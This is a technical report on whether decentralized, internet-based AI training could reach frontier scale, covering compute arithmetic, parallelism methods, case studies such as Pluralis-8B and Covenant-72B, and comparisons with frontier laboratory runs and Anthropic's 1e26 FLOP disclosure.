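# Whether decentralized AI training could reach frontier scale

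## What a training run needs and what decentralizing it changes

Decentralized training means training one AI model on machines that are in many places and that either have several owners or communicate over ordinary internet links. Usually, one company trains its model in a datacenter, on chips that it owns or rents and that are connected by a purpose-built network. Several startups, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research, have trained language models over the internet, which shows that the method works. People disagree about whether such a run could reach frontier scale, the amount of computation used to train the most capable current models.

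The answer matters to governments because, as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) pointed out, much AI policy assumes that only a very few organizations can gather enough computing power to train a powerful system. Loose federations that pool their chips across the world would undermine that assumption. Large companies also split training runs between their own distant sites, over private fibre. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, call this "organizational decentralization". This report counts such runs as centralized because they have one owner and fast links.

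### One update, many times over

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts a little at a time. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, breaks one update into three steps. In the forward pass, the model receives a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). In the backward pass, the software computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the prediction error. Then the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the error. Recent models use batches of roughly 4 million to 60 million tokens, so a run over trillions of tokens takes hundreds of thousands of updates.

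A single chip cannot train a large model, first because it has too little memory. Training requires storing the parameters, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup. Hugging Face calculates that a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes, but Nvidia's H100, a standard datacenter chip, has only 80.

### Counting the work

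Time is the other reason, and to see it one has to count. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways to estimate that total, one from the model and one from the hardware. The estimate from the model is

**C = 6 × N × D**

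where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from the steps above. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs twice as much, another 4. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, and for a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only part of itself on each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

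For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives 6 × 1e10 × 1e12 = 6e22 FLOP, a 6 followed by 22 zeros. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, contains the same calculation for one of Prime Intellect's models. The formula also matches a figure in the European Commission's guidelines, which put a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens at 7.5e22 FLOP, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models above 1e25 FLOP, about 170 times the 10-billion-parameter example.

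The estimate from the hardware multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and their utilization. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easy to confuse with FLOP. Utilization, often called MFU in the technical literature, is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into training arithmetic. It falls when a chip waits for data from another chip. It also falls when a chip repeats calculations to save memory, because the measure counts only the operations that the forward and backward passes require.

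The two estimates should agree, so comparing them is a useful check on any published claim. The online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, in *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, gives a planning example for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Training the model's 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3e24 FLOP. About 18,800 of Google's TPU v5p chips, each with a peak of 4.59e14 FLOP/s and running at 50% utilization, would supply that in 17 days.

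An H100 peaks at about 1e15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At an assumed utilization of 40%, a single H100 would take nearly five years to perform the smaller example's 6e22 FLOP, even if the model fitted in its memory. A thousand H100s would finish in under two days if splitting the work among them added no overhead.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because it relies on paper specifications. This matters a good deal for decentralized training, because a chip behind a home router may do far less useful work than the same chip in a datacenter, even though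 both have the same H100-equivalent rating.

### Copies and slices

In this report, a node is a participating machine or a tightly connected group of chips. There are two main ways to share a training run among distant nodes.

In data parallelism, every node holds a replica, a full copy of the model, and processes its own part of the batch. Each node computes different gradients because it processes different text. Before the optimizer step, the nodes average these gradients so that every replica gets the same update and they all stay identical. This exchange is called synchronization. Without it, the nodes would train separate models, each on a fraction of the data.

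The amount of data in a synchronization depends on the size of the model, not on how much text each node has just processed. How To Scale Your Model uses this to show that a chip stays busy only if its share of the batch, in tokens, exceeds the ratio of its computing speed to its link speed. For a TPU v5p on one axis of its dedicated network, the threshold is about 2,550 tokens per update. If each chip's link were a thousand times slower, which is still about 1.4 gigabits per second counting both directions, the threshold would rise to about 2.5 million tokens, and a batch of 60 million tokens could keep only about two dozen chips busy. Larger batches would help, but beyond some size they bring diminishing returns in learning.

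Data parallelism also requires every node to have room for a full copy of the model. Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, told Fortune (2025) that his company takes a different approach because, if every computer must download the entire model, small computers limit the model's size.

Pipeline parallelism removes that ceiling by cutting the model into slices. A language model consists of layers that run one after another, so one node can hold the first few layers, another node the next few, and so on. The first node runs a piece of text through its layers and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the next node. The last node computes the error, and gradients travel back along the chain. While one piece of text is in the later slices, the next can enter the earlier ones, which keeps all the nodes working. No node needs memory for the whole model, but the nodes have to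 send data across the network in both directions for every piece of text.

The two methods combine well. Several nodes can hold copies of the same slice, in which case each replica of the model is spread across a group of nodes. Datacenter operators also split the work in other ways, such as tensor parallelism, which divides the multiplications inside a single layer and needs the fastest links.

### What the datacenter supplies

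In the Pluralis technical report *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) write that ordinary large-scale training assumes fast links, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one owner.

A training run needs **fast links** between chips. Chips exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers in the same cluster, with delays of up to a few microseconds. Over the internet, Avraham and colleagues expect hundreds of mega*bits* per second and delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. With plain data parallelism, a single synchronization of a model with several billion parameters would take tens of minutes over a home connection, while a datacenter run completes the whole update in under a second. Other internet links can be much faster. Prime Intellect gives a range of 200 megabits to 100 gigabits per second between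 scattered sites, compared with up to 800 gigabits per second inside a cluster. The top of that range is five hundred times the bottom, so sweeping claims about "the internet" as a training network are suspect.

**Identical chips.** When all nodes must finish a step before any can continue, the faster ones wait for the slowest. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one site has two ageing V100 chips, another has a single gaming card and a third has a bank of newer A100s. If the work were divided equally, the A100s would sit idle for much of the time. The organizers can give faster chips more text to process, but different chips also support different number formats, and mixing formats carelessly can corrupt the combined gradients without any error message.

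A datacenter run has one owner, who controls all the hardware. Meta's run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours. Because Meta controlled the hardware, it could replace the faulty part and resume from the last saved state. In a decentralized run, a contributor can switch off a machine without warning and never return. Standard training software fixes the list of participants at the start, so a single departure stops the job. If machines leave every few minutes, the run spends its time restarting. Contributors also have different firewalls and software versions, and some may send faulty updates on purpose.

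Researchers disagree about how much the last two problems matter. Epoch AI thinks mixed hardware, unreliable participants and lack of trust make engineering harder but will not ultimately prevent large runs, and it considers bandwidth the more important problem. Luo and colleagues argue that mixed hardware, unreliable networks and institutional firewalls remain unsolved at the scale that broad participation requires. The evidence from modest-sized runs leans towards Epoch AI's view. Pluralis kept an 8.6-billion-parameter run going for 40 days while nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, but this is only weak evidence about a run thousands of times larger.

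### Exchanging less

Developers have two basic ways to cope with slow links. One is to synchronize less often. Each node makes many updates, called local steps, to its own replica of the model before it exchanges anything. This approach comes from federated learning, in which phones and other devices train a shared model without handing over their users' data. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, is the best-known family of such methods for language models. After a set number of local steps, each node calculates the change in its parameters since the last synchronization. The nodes average these changes, and a second optimizer applies the average to the shared model as if it were one large gradient. With 100 local steps per round, the nodes synchronize about a hundredth as often as they would if they did so after every step. But *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation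 in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the replicas drift apart between exchanges, so their average becomes a less accurate estimate of the update that constant synchronization would have produced.

Developers can also make each exchange smaller. Quantization stores every number in the update with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Nodes often record what they left out and add it to a later message, which is called error feedback. The compression ratio is the size of the uncompressed update divided by the size of what the nodes send, so going from 32 bits to 4 gives a ratio of 8. The savings from local steps and compression multiply, so a run with 100 local steps and a compression ratio of 8 sends about 800 times less data than plain data parallelism. Both methods can make the model learn less from the same computation.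 Compression also works on the activations in a pipeline, but local steps don't reduce this traffic because activations must cross the network for every piece of text.

### How far apart the answers are

Avraham and colleagues present their system as a path to open-source training at the frontier. Jake Brukhman, whose firm CoinFund invests in decentralized AI companies, assumes in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) that the gap will eventually close, and expects open networks to outgrow what any nation can build. He cites Epoch AI's growth figures, but Epoch AI itself drew nearly the opposite conclusion from them. It judged frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but did not expect decentralized projects to gather enough computing power this decade. Dong and colleagues warn that the gap in quality may widen as models grow. Clark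 (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, described a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 20 scattered groups of chips as something people would have liked in 2023 or 2024, and "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

Part of this disagreement comes from using "frontier scale" in two senses. It can mean the compute used in the largest training run to date, or the least compute needed to reach top capability, which may be much lower. Decentralized training could catch up by the second measure without catching up by the first.

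The first step in checking a claim from either side is to establish who owns the machines and how easily the owners can withdraw them. The second is to measure the gap in FLOP between the largest decentralized runs and the frontier. The third is to check whether the network links can keep up, which depends on the model's size, the number of local steps and the compression ratio. The compute lost to waiting and to poorer learning then has to be subtracted. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software scores the results, needs a separate look because its work may be easier to distribute. The next step is to estimate the cost of each useful FLOP and the amount of computing power a project could realistically gather. It is worth estimating when decentralized training could catch up only once those figures are available. The risk of serious harm is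 considered last, since a decentralized model might cause it without ever reaching the frontier.

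## Who owns the machines: volunteer swarms, open networks and pooled rented clusters

Two teams reported in 2026 on training runs that anyone on the internet could join. Pluralis-8B, the 40-day run on the Agora system, required each participant to have one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a high-end gaming PC has. Covenant-72B required a server with at least eight B200s, Nvidia datacenter chips one generation newer than the H100. Avraham and colleagues call the Pluralis run "permissionless", and Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) use the same word for theirs in *Covenant-72B*. Both uses are fair, because the word refers only to who may apply, not to the hardware an applicant must own.

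In this report, a volunteer swarm is a pool of mostly consumer machines that many individuals lend and can withdraw at any time. Pooled rented clusters are a few groups of datacenter chips in different places that professional operators rent out or lend for one training run. An open network is any pool that admits everyone who meets its technical requirements, so it can consist of gaming PCs, datacenter servers or both.

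The ceilings differ a lot. A volunteer swarm can grow only as far as individuals own suitable machines and choose to leave them running. Pooled clusters can use the same chips as the leading laboratories, and an organizer with enough money can order more of them, in competition with everyone else who wants to rent those chips. Six questions are usually enough to tell what a claim about decentralized training is really about:

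1. Who owns the chips?
2. What chips are they, and how many does each participant bring?
3. How fast are the links, in both bandwidth and delay?
4. Who may join?
5. Who can stop the run?
6. Did the participants share the work of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, or only a later stage?

### What the participants brought

How a run divides the model largely determines which machines can take part. Covenant-72B uses data parallelism between participants, so each holds a full replica. At the common 16 bytes per parameter, training a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1,150 gigabytes of memory, as much as 48 gaming cards of 24 gigabytes each. A Covenant participant spreads its replica over a server's eight fast-linked chips and moves whatever they don't currently need into the server's ordinary memory.

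INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by Prime Intellect, worked the same way with a smaller, 10-billion-parameter model. According to Lidin and colleagues, it had up to 14 nodes with eight H100s each, or 112 in total. Even this model would need about 160 gigabytes of memory, far more than a gaming card has.

Pluralis could accept contributors with a single graphics card because it cut its model into seven slices. Each contributor held one of the five middle slices, which had 4 of the model's 32 layers each. The software also kept the optimizer's running averages in the computer's ordinary memory to free space on the card. That helps explain why contributors also needed 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which few home PCs have.

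The machines that joined were often well above the minimum. Two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, made up 55% of the 330 contributor nodes. The rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a datacenter card. The median node had 504 gigabytes of system memory and a download speed of 703 megabits per second, and the fastest connection reached 7.7 gigabits per second. That much memory is normal in a server but very unusual in a home, so many of these "consumer" cards were probably in rented or institutional machines. The mix also shifted away from gaming cards during the run. By late June they were about 40% of the machines online, while the L40S and one workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, made up 58%.

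Pluralis supplied much of the computing power itself. Only its own machines took part in the first 5,000 updates. After that, it kept 44 nodes in the run (8 on the first slice, 16 on the last and 4 on each slice in between), alongside about 60 contributors at any one time. Avraham and colleagues list the peak speed of the chips on each slice during a stable stretch of the run. The first and last slices, which contributors could not join, had 30% of the total. If Pluralis used the same chips on the middle slices as on those two, its share of the total was about 56%. The description "predominantly consumer GPUs" therefore fits the number of contributors much better than the computing power.

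Together, these machines had a peak speed of about 4e16 FLOP/s, the same as 40 H100s or five of INTELLECT-1's 14 nodes. Node counts are therefore nearly useless for comparing runs unless the size of each node is also given.

CrowdGPT, from December 2026, is nearer to the popular picture of decentralized training because it ran on home PCs, but it trained a very small model. If every participant has to hold a full replica, a 24-gigabyte card has room for a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most home PCs have less memory than that. A very small model avoids this limit and keeps each synchronization short even on a slow connection. CrowdGPT is therefore evidence that home PCs can train together, but it doesn't test the memory and communication problems that make large models hard for them.

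### How fast the links are

Epoch AI puts a typical consumer upload speed at around 60 megabits per second. Covenant-72B did not need much more. Lidin and colleagues measured its exchanges with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second and uploads to 110, speeds that good home broadband can reach in some places. A household with that connection would still lack the eight B200 GPUs.

Core Automation's run of November 2026 is at the other end of the range. The company joined two sites about 9,000 miles apart by a link of 25 gigabits per second, roughly 400 times the consumer upload speed and 125 times the download speed that Pluralis required. Light in optical fibre takes about 72 milliseconds to travel that distance, so a message and its reply need at least 145. Pluralis turned away machines with a delay above 80 milliseconds, and by that rule it would have refused a connection between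 these two sites. The delay is negligible for replicas that synchronize every few minutes, but in a pipeline it recurs at each crossing from one slice to the next.

Core Automation's run is also a borderline case of decentralized training. If one owner controlled both sites and had exclusive use of the line between them, the run belongs with the private networks of the large cloud companies. If the sites had different owners, or if the traffic went over the ordinary internet, it was a decentralized run with two participants. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a full-scale version with a single owner, in which a new dedicated network links an Atlanta site with room for hundreds of thousands of chips to AI clusters elsewhere.

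### Who lets participants in

Prime Intellect approved INTELLECT-1's contributors in advance, and Nous Research did the same for Consilience, its 40-billion-parameter model. An organizer who knows the participants has less need to guard against sabotage or check that a machine can do its share, while open runs have to use software for both.

In the Pluralis run, a central service called the Authorizer decided which nodes could join. It checked each applicant's hardware and connection, confirmed that the machine was running an unmodified copy of the software, and assigned it to the slice that most needed help. It also limited the run to about 60 contributors at a time. The service received 3.3 million requests to join, most of them automatic retries, and refused 99.98%, nearly always because the run was full. All the requests came from 612 internet addresses, of which 208 got in at least once,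 typically after several hours.

After admission, new contributors still had to wait before their work counted. A node's copy of its slice was usually out of date by the time it finished downloading, so the node spent 400 updates only receiving corrections from the others and another 100 processing text without its results counting. At the run's usual pace, that is nearly seven hours. Somebody who lent a gaming PC for an evening would have taken it back before it contributed anything to the averaged model. The design suits machines that stay on for days, which is one more reason to think that servers did much of the computation.

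Covenant-72B instead let anyone with the hardware submit updates, and a program called a validator selected which ones to use in each round. The validator applied a participant's update to the model and measured how much the prediction error fell on a small sample of text. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. If the update helped more on the other text, the participant got a negative score, since it had probably copied someone else's work or skipped its own. Testing every update would be slow, so the validator tested only some of them each round and kept a running ranking. It also scaled down unusually large updates so that no participant could dominate the average.

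At most 20 participants could contribute to a round. On average, 24.4 submitted updates and the validator used 16.9, so around three in ten submissions went unused. This was partly deliberate, because the organizers wanted a few spare participants ready to replace anyone who left. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network on which people supply computing power for AI work, so they were closer to paid contractors than to volunteers.

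Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participant identities on the blockchain over the whole run. They treat this as a lower bound because an identity can pass from one owner to another. The count could also overstate the number of operators, because it doesn't rule out one operator holding several identities.

Rewards did not guarantee a steady supply of machines. Partway through training, participation was lower than the organizers had planned, so they had to hold the learning rate (the size of each update) constant for 13,500 steps to make the run last long enough to get through its training text. A company that has reserved its own cluster rarely has to change its training schedule because some chips were unavailable.

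### Who can stop the run

No single contributor could stop either of the open runs. A large group of machines left Pluralis-8B at once about two thirds of the way through. The model's error rose briefly, then recovered within a few thousand updates. Avraham and colleagues suggest that an operator may have withdrawn or a computing provider may have had an outage. Either would mean that many supposedly independent machines depended on one party.

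Pluralis could have ended the run at any time, because only its machines held the first and last slices and did the averaging when copies of a slice synchronized. It could also remove any contributor by declining to renew the short-lived digital pass each one needed. Avraham and colleagues write that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", although they hope to remove the dependence later.

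They also present it as a feature of their approach that no single party ever has the complete model. That was true of the contributors in this run, whose 330 nodes lacked the first and last slices even when taken together. The claim is harder to accept for Pluralis, which had all the parts because it had machines on every slice and regularly saved copies of each slice.

Every participant in Covenant-72B had the whole model. If the organizers had walked away, a group of participants could in principle have continued from their own copies, but they would have needed a new way to choose and exchange updates. The run relied on a central validator to select the updates, and all of them passed through storage run by Cloudflare. For a government that wants to know whether it could halt a run like this, a list of such services may be more useful than a map of the machines.

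### Which stage the participants shared

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes, the most of any run in this section. The company started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it further with reinforcement learning instead of pretraining a new model. The scattered nodes generated attempts at tasks, and separate training nodes used the scored attempts to update the model. The run is good evidence about distributing reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether 800 scattered nodes could have produced QwQ-32B itself.

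Prime Intellect is known for decentralized runs, but Epoch AI notes that the company ran INTELLECT-3, a larger project of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in a centralized setting. The quality of INTELLECT-3 is therefore not evidence for decentralized training, except to the extent that the company can reuse the software.

| Run | Machines and links | Who took part | What it is evidence about |
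|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdGPT | Home PCs | Owners of home PCs | Home computers training a very small model |
| Pluralis-8B | One card per contributor, at least 24 GB; at least 200 Mbit/s; 44 company nodes | Anyone who passed the checks, about 60 at a time | A mixed pool of gaming, workstation and datacenter cards around a company's core |
| Covenant-72B | At least eight B200s per participant; ordinary internet links | Anyone with the hardware, up to 20 per round | An open pool of datacenter servers |
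| INTELLECT-1 | Eight H100s per node, up to 14 nodes; ordinary internet links | Approved contributors | A closed pool of datacenter servers |
| Core Automation | Two sites about 9,000 miles apart; 25 Gbit/s | Two sites | Training across a long, fast link |
| INTELLECT-2 | More than 800 nodes | Scattered nodes that generated attempts | Reinforcement learning, not pretraining |
| INTELLECT-3 | A centralized setting | Prime Intellect | Centralized training |

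### Matching the evidence to the claim

The most common mistake is to cite a result from pooled clusters as proof of what home computers can do. In the training of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, a typical round combined the work of about 17 well-equipped servers. The organizers correctly stress that the run had open participation and used ordinary internet links, which can easily give readers the impression that a crowd of hobbyists trained the model. To replace one of the servers with gaming PCs, the organizers would have to run a pipeline across dozens of homes, which the Covenant run did not test.

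Pluralis-8B is better evidence for volunteer swarms, since individual gaming cards did useful work on a model too large to fit on any one of them. However, the run relied on a company's machines at both ends of the pipeline and at the centre of every synchronization. Doing without the company might be easy, but nobody has shown that yet with a model of this size.

Sceptics underestimate pooled clusters when they judge them by home broadband. Epoch AI calculates that replicas connected at 60 megabits per second can synchronize in under ten minutes only if the model has no more than about 600 million parameters, assuming they send every number at 32-bit precision. That is a fair limit for a household that uses no compression. At Core Automation's 25 gigabits per second, the same calculation gives a limit of more than 230 billion parameters. Professional operators can buy connections that fast,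 and Prime Intellect puts the fastest links between separate sites at four times that speed.

A rented cluster is normally more reliable than a home PC, because it stays up for as long as someone pays for it. Covenant's shortage of participants is a reason not to overstate this, but the owners of its servers were free to leave. An organizer who rents machines on a fixed-term contract is much less likely to lose them.

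Pooled clusters would still be hard to scale to 100,000 datacenter chips. At Covenant's minimum of eight chips per participant, an organizer would need 12,500 participants, and Covenant never combined more than 20 in a round. With 20 participants, each would have to bring 5,000 chips. Few organizations have that many to spare, and those that do are mostly cloud companies and AI developers with their own plans for them.

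## How far the largest decentralized runs are from the frontier

Covenant-72B, probably the largest decentralized pretraining run so far, took about 4.8e23 FLOP. The biggest runs at the leading laboratories probably take 1,000 to 2,000 times as much, but this range depends on outsiders' estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP, which is about 200 times as much as Covenant-72B.

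### The decentralized runs

For Covenant-72B, the formula C = 6 × N × D gives 6 × 72e9 × 1.1e12 = 4.8e23 FLOP.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | about 0.5 trillion | 2.6e22 FLOP |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 FLOP |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9e23 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 FLOP |

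In March 2026 Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind in both compute and model size. If someone has finished a run twice as large since then, every ratio in this section halves.

Consilience makes the claim slightly less certain. Epoch AI gave a range of 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP for the largest decentralized runs of 2025, and Consilience had by far the most parameters of the runs Epoch listed. With 40 billion parameters, it would need 2.5 trillion training tokens to reach 6e23 FLOP, about twice the number Lidin and colleagues give for the version they tested. They also describe the run as ongoing, so the two figures may refer to different amounts of training. Replacing 4.8e23 with 6e23 would shrink the gap to the frontier by only a fifth, so the uncertainty doesn't matter much here.

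Some training runs get much less capability out of their compute than others. Lidin and colleagues tested several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% with about a fifth of Consilience's compute, and Covenant-72B scored 67.1%. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a datacenter with about 8.4e23 FLOP, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B is therefore the sensible run to compare with the frontier, since it has the largest well-documented compute total and produced a capable model.

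The gap is much wider for volunteer swarms. Pluralis-8B, the closest example to a large swarm, used about one eighteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B, and Pluralis supplied much of that from its own machines.

### The largest runs at the leading laboratories

Laboratories rarely publish how much compute they use for training, so outsiders estimate it, often from the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's 2025 flagship model, Grok 4, took about 5e26 FLOP to train, roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. In 2025, before Covenant-72B was finished, Epoch AI also put the gap between frontier and decentralized runs at a factor of 1,000, but its range for decentralized runs spanned a factor of ten. INTELLECT-1, at the bottom of that range, used about 1/8,000 of Grok 4's compute.

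OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably took more compute to train than Grok 4. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company pretrained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, 2026). It was OpenAI's largest training project up to that point.

A chip count determines the total compute only roughly. If the chips were B200s, which peak at about 2.25e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and ran at 40% utilization, a hundred thousand of them would deliver 9e19 FLOP/s. At that rate, they would reach a little under 5e26 FLOP in two months and 1e27 in about 130 days. So 1e27 is a plausible round number for Astra, though half or twice that would be plausible too.

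The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also estimated 1e27 FLOP for Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, based on the company's total computing power. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos release, quotes this guess and adds that Epoch AI's long-run trend in training compute would predict about the same figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither the chip supply nor the trend shows how long Anthropic trained Mythos. A frontier run of 1e27 FLOP would use about 2,100 times as much compute as Covenant-72B's training run.

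### What Anthropic disclosed

Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The source is a statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who published previously undisclosed company figures on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He mentioned training compute in passing while responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories limit how far they lower pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

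*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage stating that in many cases the models used "considerably less". It also reports a clarification on social media that the total includes the reinforcement learning after pretraining. This rules out one explanation, that Anthropic counted only pretraining and left out an expensive second stage.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 1e26 FLOP as the threshold for defining frontier models. For most of its models, Anthropic therefore revealed only whether training compute was above or below that threshold. A Claude model trained with 9e25 FLOP would have used 190 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, while one trained with 2e25 FLOP would have used only about 40 times as much, and both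 would fall below the threshold.

According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan attributes most of the current growth in capability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 1e26 FLOP on any single run. He also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and synthetic training data require a great deal of it. Most of that compute is not counted in the total for the final run. A decentralized project that copied only the final run would need to get the training recipe from another source.

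In 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", as quoted on Simon Willison's blog. Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger, and some of them probably are.

### The models that may be above the line

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that the exceptions could include all of Anthropic's strongest models. He reads the disclosure as consistent with Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 1e26 FLOP. The models below that threshold would then include some from the Opus series, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

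A lot depends on Opus 5.5. Anthropic has an internal index that combines many capability tests, and 机器之心 gives the scores from Kaplan's post:

- Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, scored 179.4.
- Opus 5.5 scored 177.4.
- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, although Anthropic tested it in a different configuration from its own models.

If Opus 5.5 took less than 1e26 FLOP, that was enough compute in September 2026 to train a model within two points of the best one Anthropic had released by December. If Nesov is right that it took more, the disclosure may not show how much compute a current frontier model takes. A model that pushes the frontier in the spring can be well behind by the end of the year. For example, the score rose from 169.9 for Fable 5 to 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

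The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic had three unreleased models on the same charts, and the newest scored 186.3, nearly seven points above Fable 5.2. If the frontier includes unreleased models, the 1e26 figure doesn't apply to it.

Nesov also revised his own estimate after the disclosure, which shows how far off a careful outsider can be. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models used about 650 billion parameters per token and were trained on 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 78 trillion tokens and 6 × 650e9 × 78e12 = 3e26 FLOP. He now thinks 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter are more likely, which gives 27 trillion tokens and 7.3e25 FLOP. The total fell by a factor of four, although each of the two inputs changed by a factor of two or less. The estimates for Grok 4 and Astra also come from outside the companies, and I see no reason to trust them to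 better than a factor of two or three.

### What each ratio measures

| Frontier value | Basis | Multiple of Covenant-72B | Multiple of Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e27 FLOP | Rough estimate for the largest runs of 2026 | about 2,100 | about 38,000 |
| 5e26 FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 (2025) | about 1,000 | about 19,000 |
| 1e26 FLOP | Upper limit for most Claude models released in 2026 | about 210 | about 3,800 |

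The values of 1e27 and 5e26 are for the largest run, so they are the right ones for testing a claim that decentralized projects will match the scale of the biggest laboratories. The 5e26 estimate, for Grok 4, is firmer, but that model is over a year old, so 1e27 is the better guess for December 2026.

The 1e26 figure is closer to the other meaning of frontier scale, the smallest run that reaches top capability. It assumes that the decentralized project has Anthropic's unpublished methods. Nesov guesses that the training improvements of 2026 made each FLOP about three times as effective. On his numbers, a model as good as Fable 5 would take 1e26 FLOP with those improvements and 3e26 without them, and a model as good as Fable 5.2 would take more. A project without the improvements would therefore need more than 600 times the training compute of Covenant-72B to match Fable 5, Anthropic's best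 public model in June.

The gap to the top-capability run that used the least compute is therefore probably between 100 and 1,000 times. A ratio of 200 is reasonable for a project with a leading laboratory's methods, and optimistic for one without them. Even a gap of 100 times is large, but it is small enough that backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters.

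### Comparing speeds

Epoch AI also estimated computing speeds for Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at an effective 9e17 FLOP/s, and for Microsoft's Fairwater datacenter in Atlanta, at about 3e20. By these estimates, the datacenter is about 300 times faster, a much smaller gap than the one between the largest decentralized and frontier runs.

The Templar figure is almost certainly too high. At 9e17 FLOP/s, Covenant-72B's 4.8e23 FLOP would have taken about six days. The settings that Lidin and colleagues published imply a far longer run:

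1. In each round, a participant took 30 local steps, each on 192 passages of 2,048 tokens. That is 11.8 million tokens.
2. The validator used 16.9 participants' updates in an average round, so a round covered about 199 million tokens.
3. At that rate, 1.1 trillion tokens take about 5,500 rounds.
4. A round lasted 20 minutes, plus 70 seconds for the exchange, so 5,500 rounds take about 81 days.

With the maximum of 20 participants in every round, the run would still have taken 68 days. Dividing 4.8e23 FLOP by 81 days gives an average of about 6.8e16 FLOP/s, one thirteenth of Epoch AI's figure.

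The hardware leads to the same conclusion. Seventeen servers with eight B200s each could reach 9e17 FLOP/s only if every chip delivered about 6.6e15 FLOP/s, which is more than its peak even in 8-bit arithmetic (about 4.5e15). Some participants used more than eight chips, but this would not have raised the total, because each participant processed a fixed amount of text per round. The 9e17 figure may be a peak speed. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates, and if each had eight B200s, their combined 8-bit peak was 8.8e17 FLOP/s.

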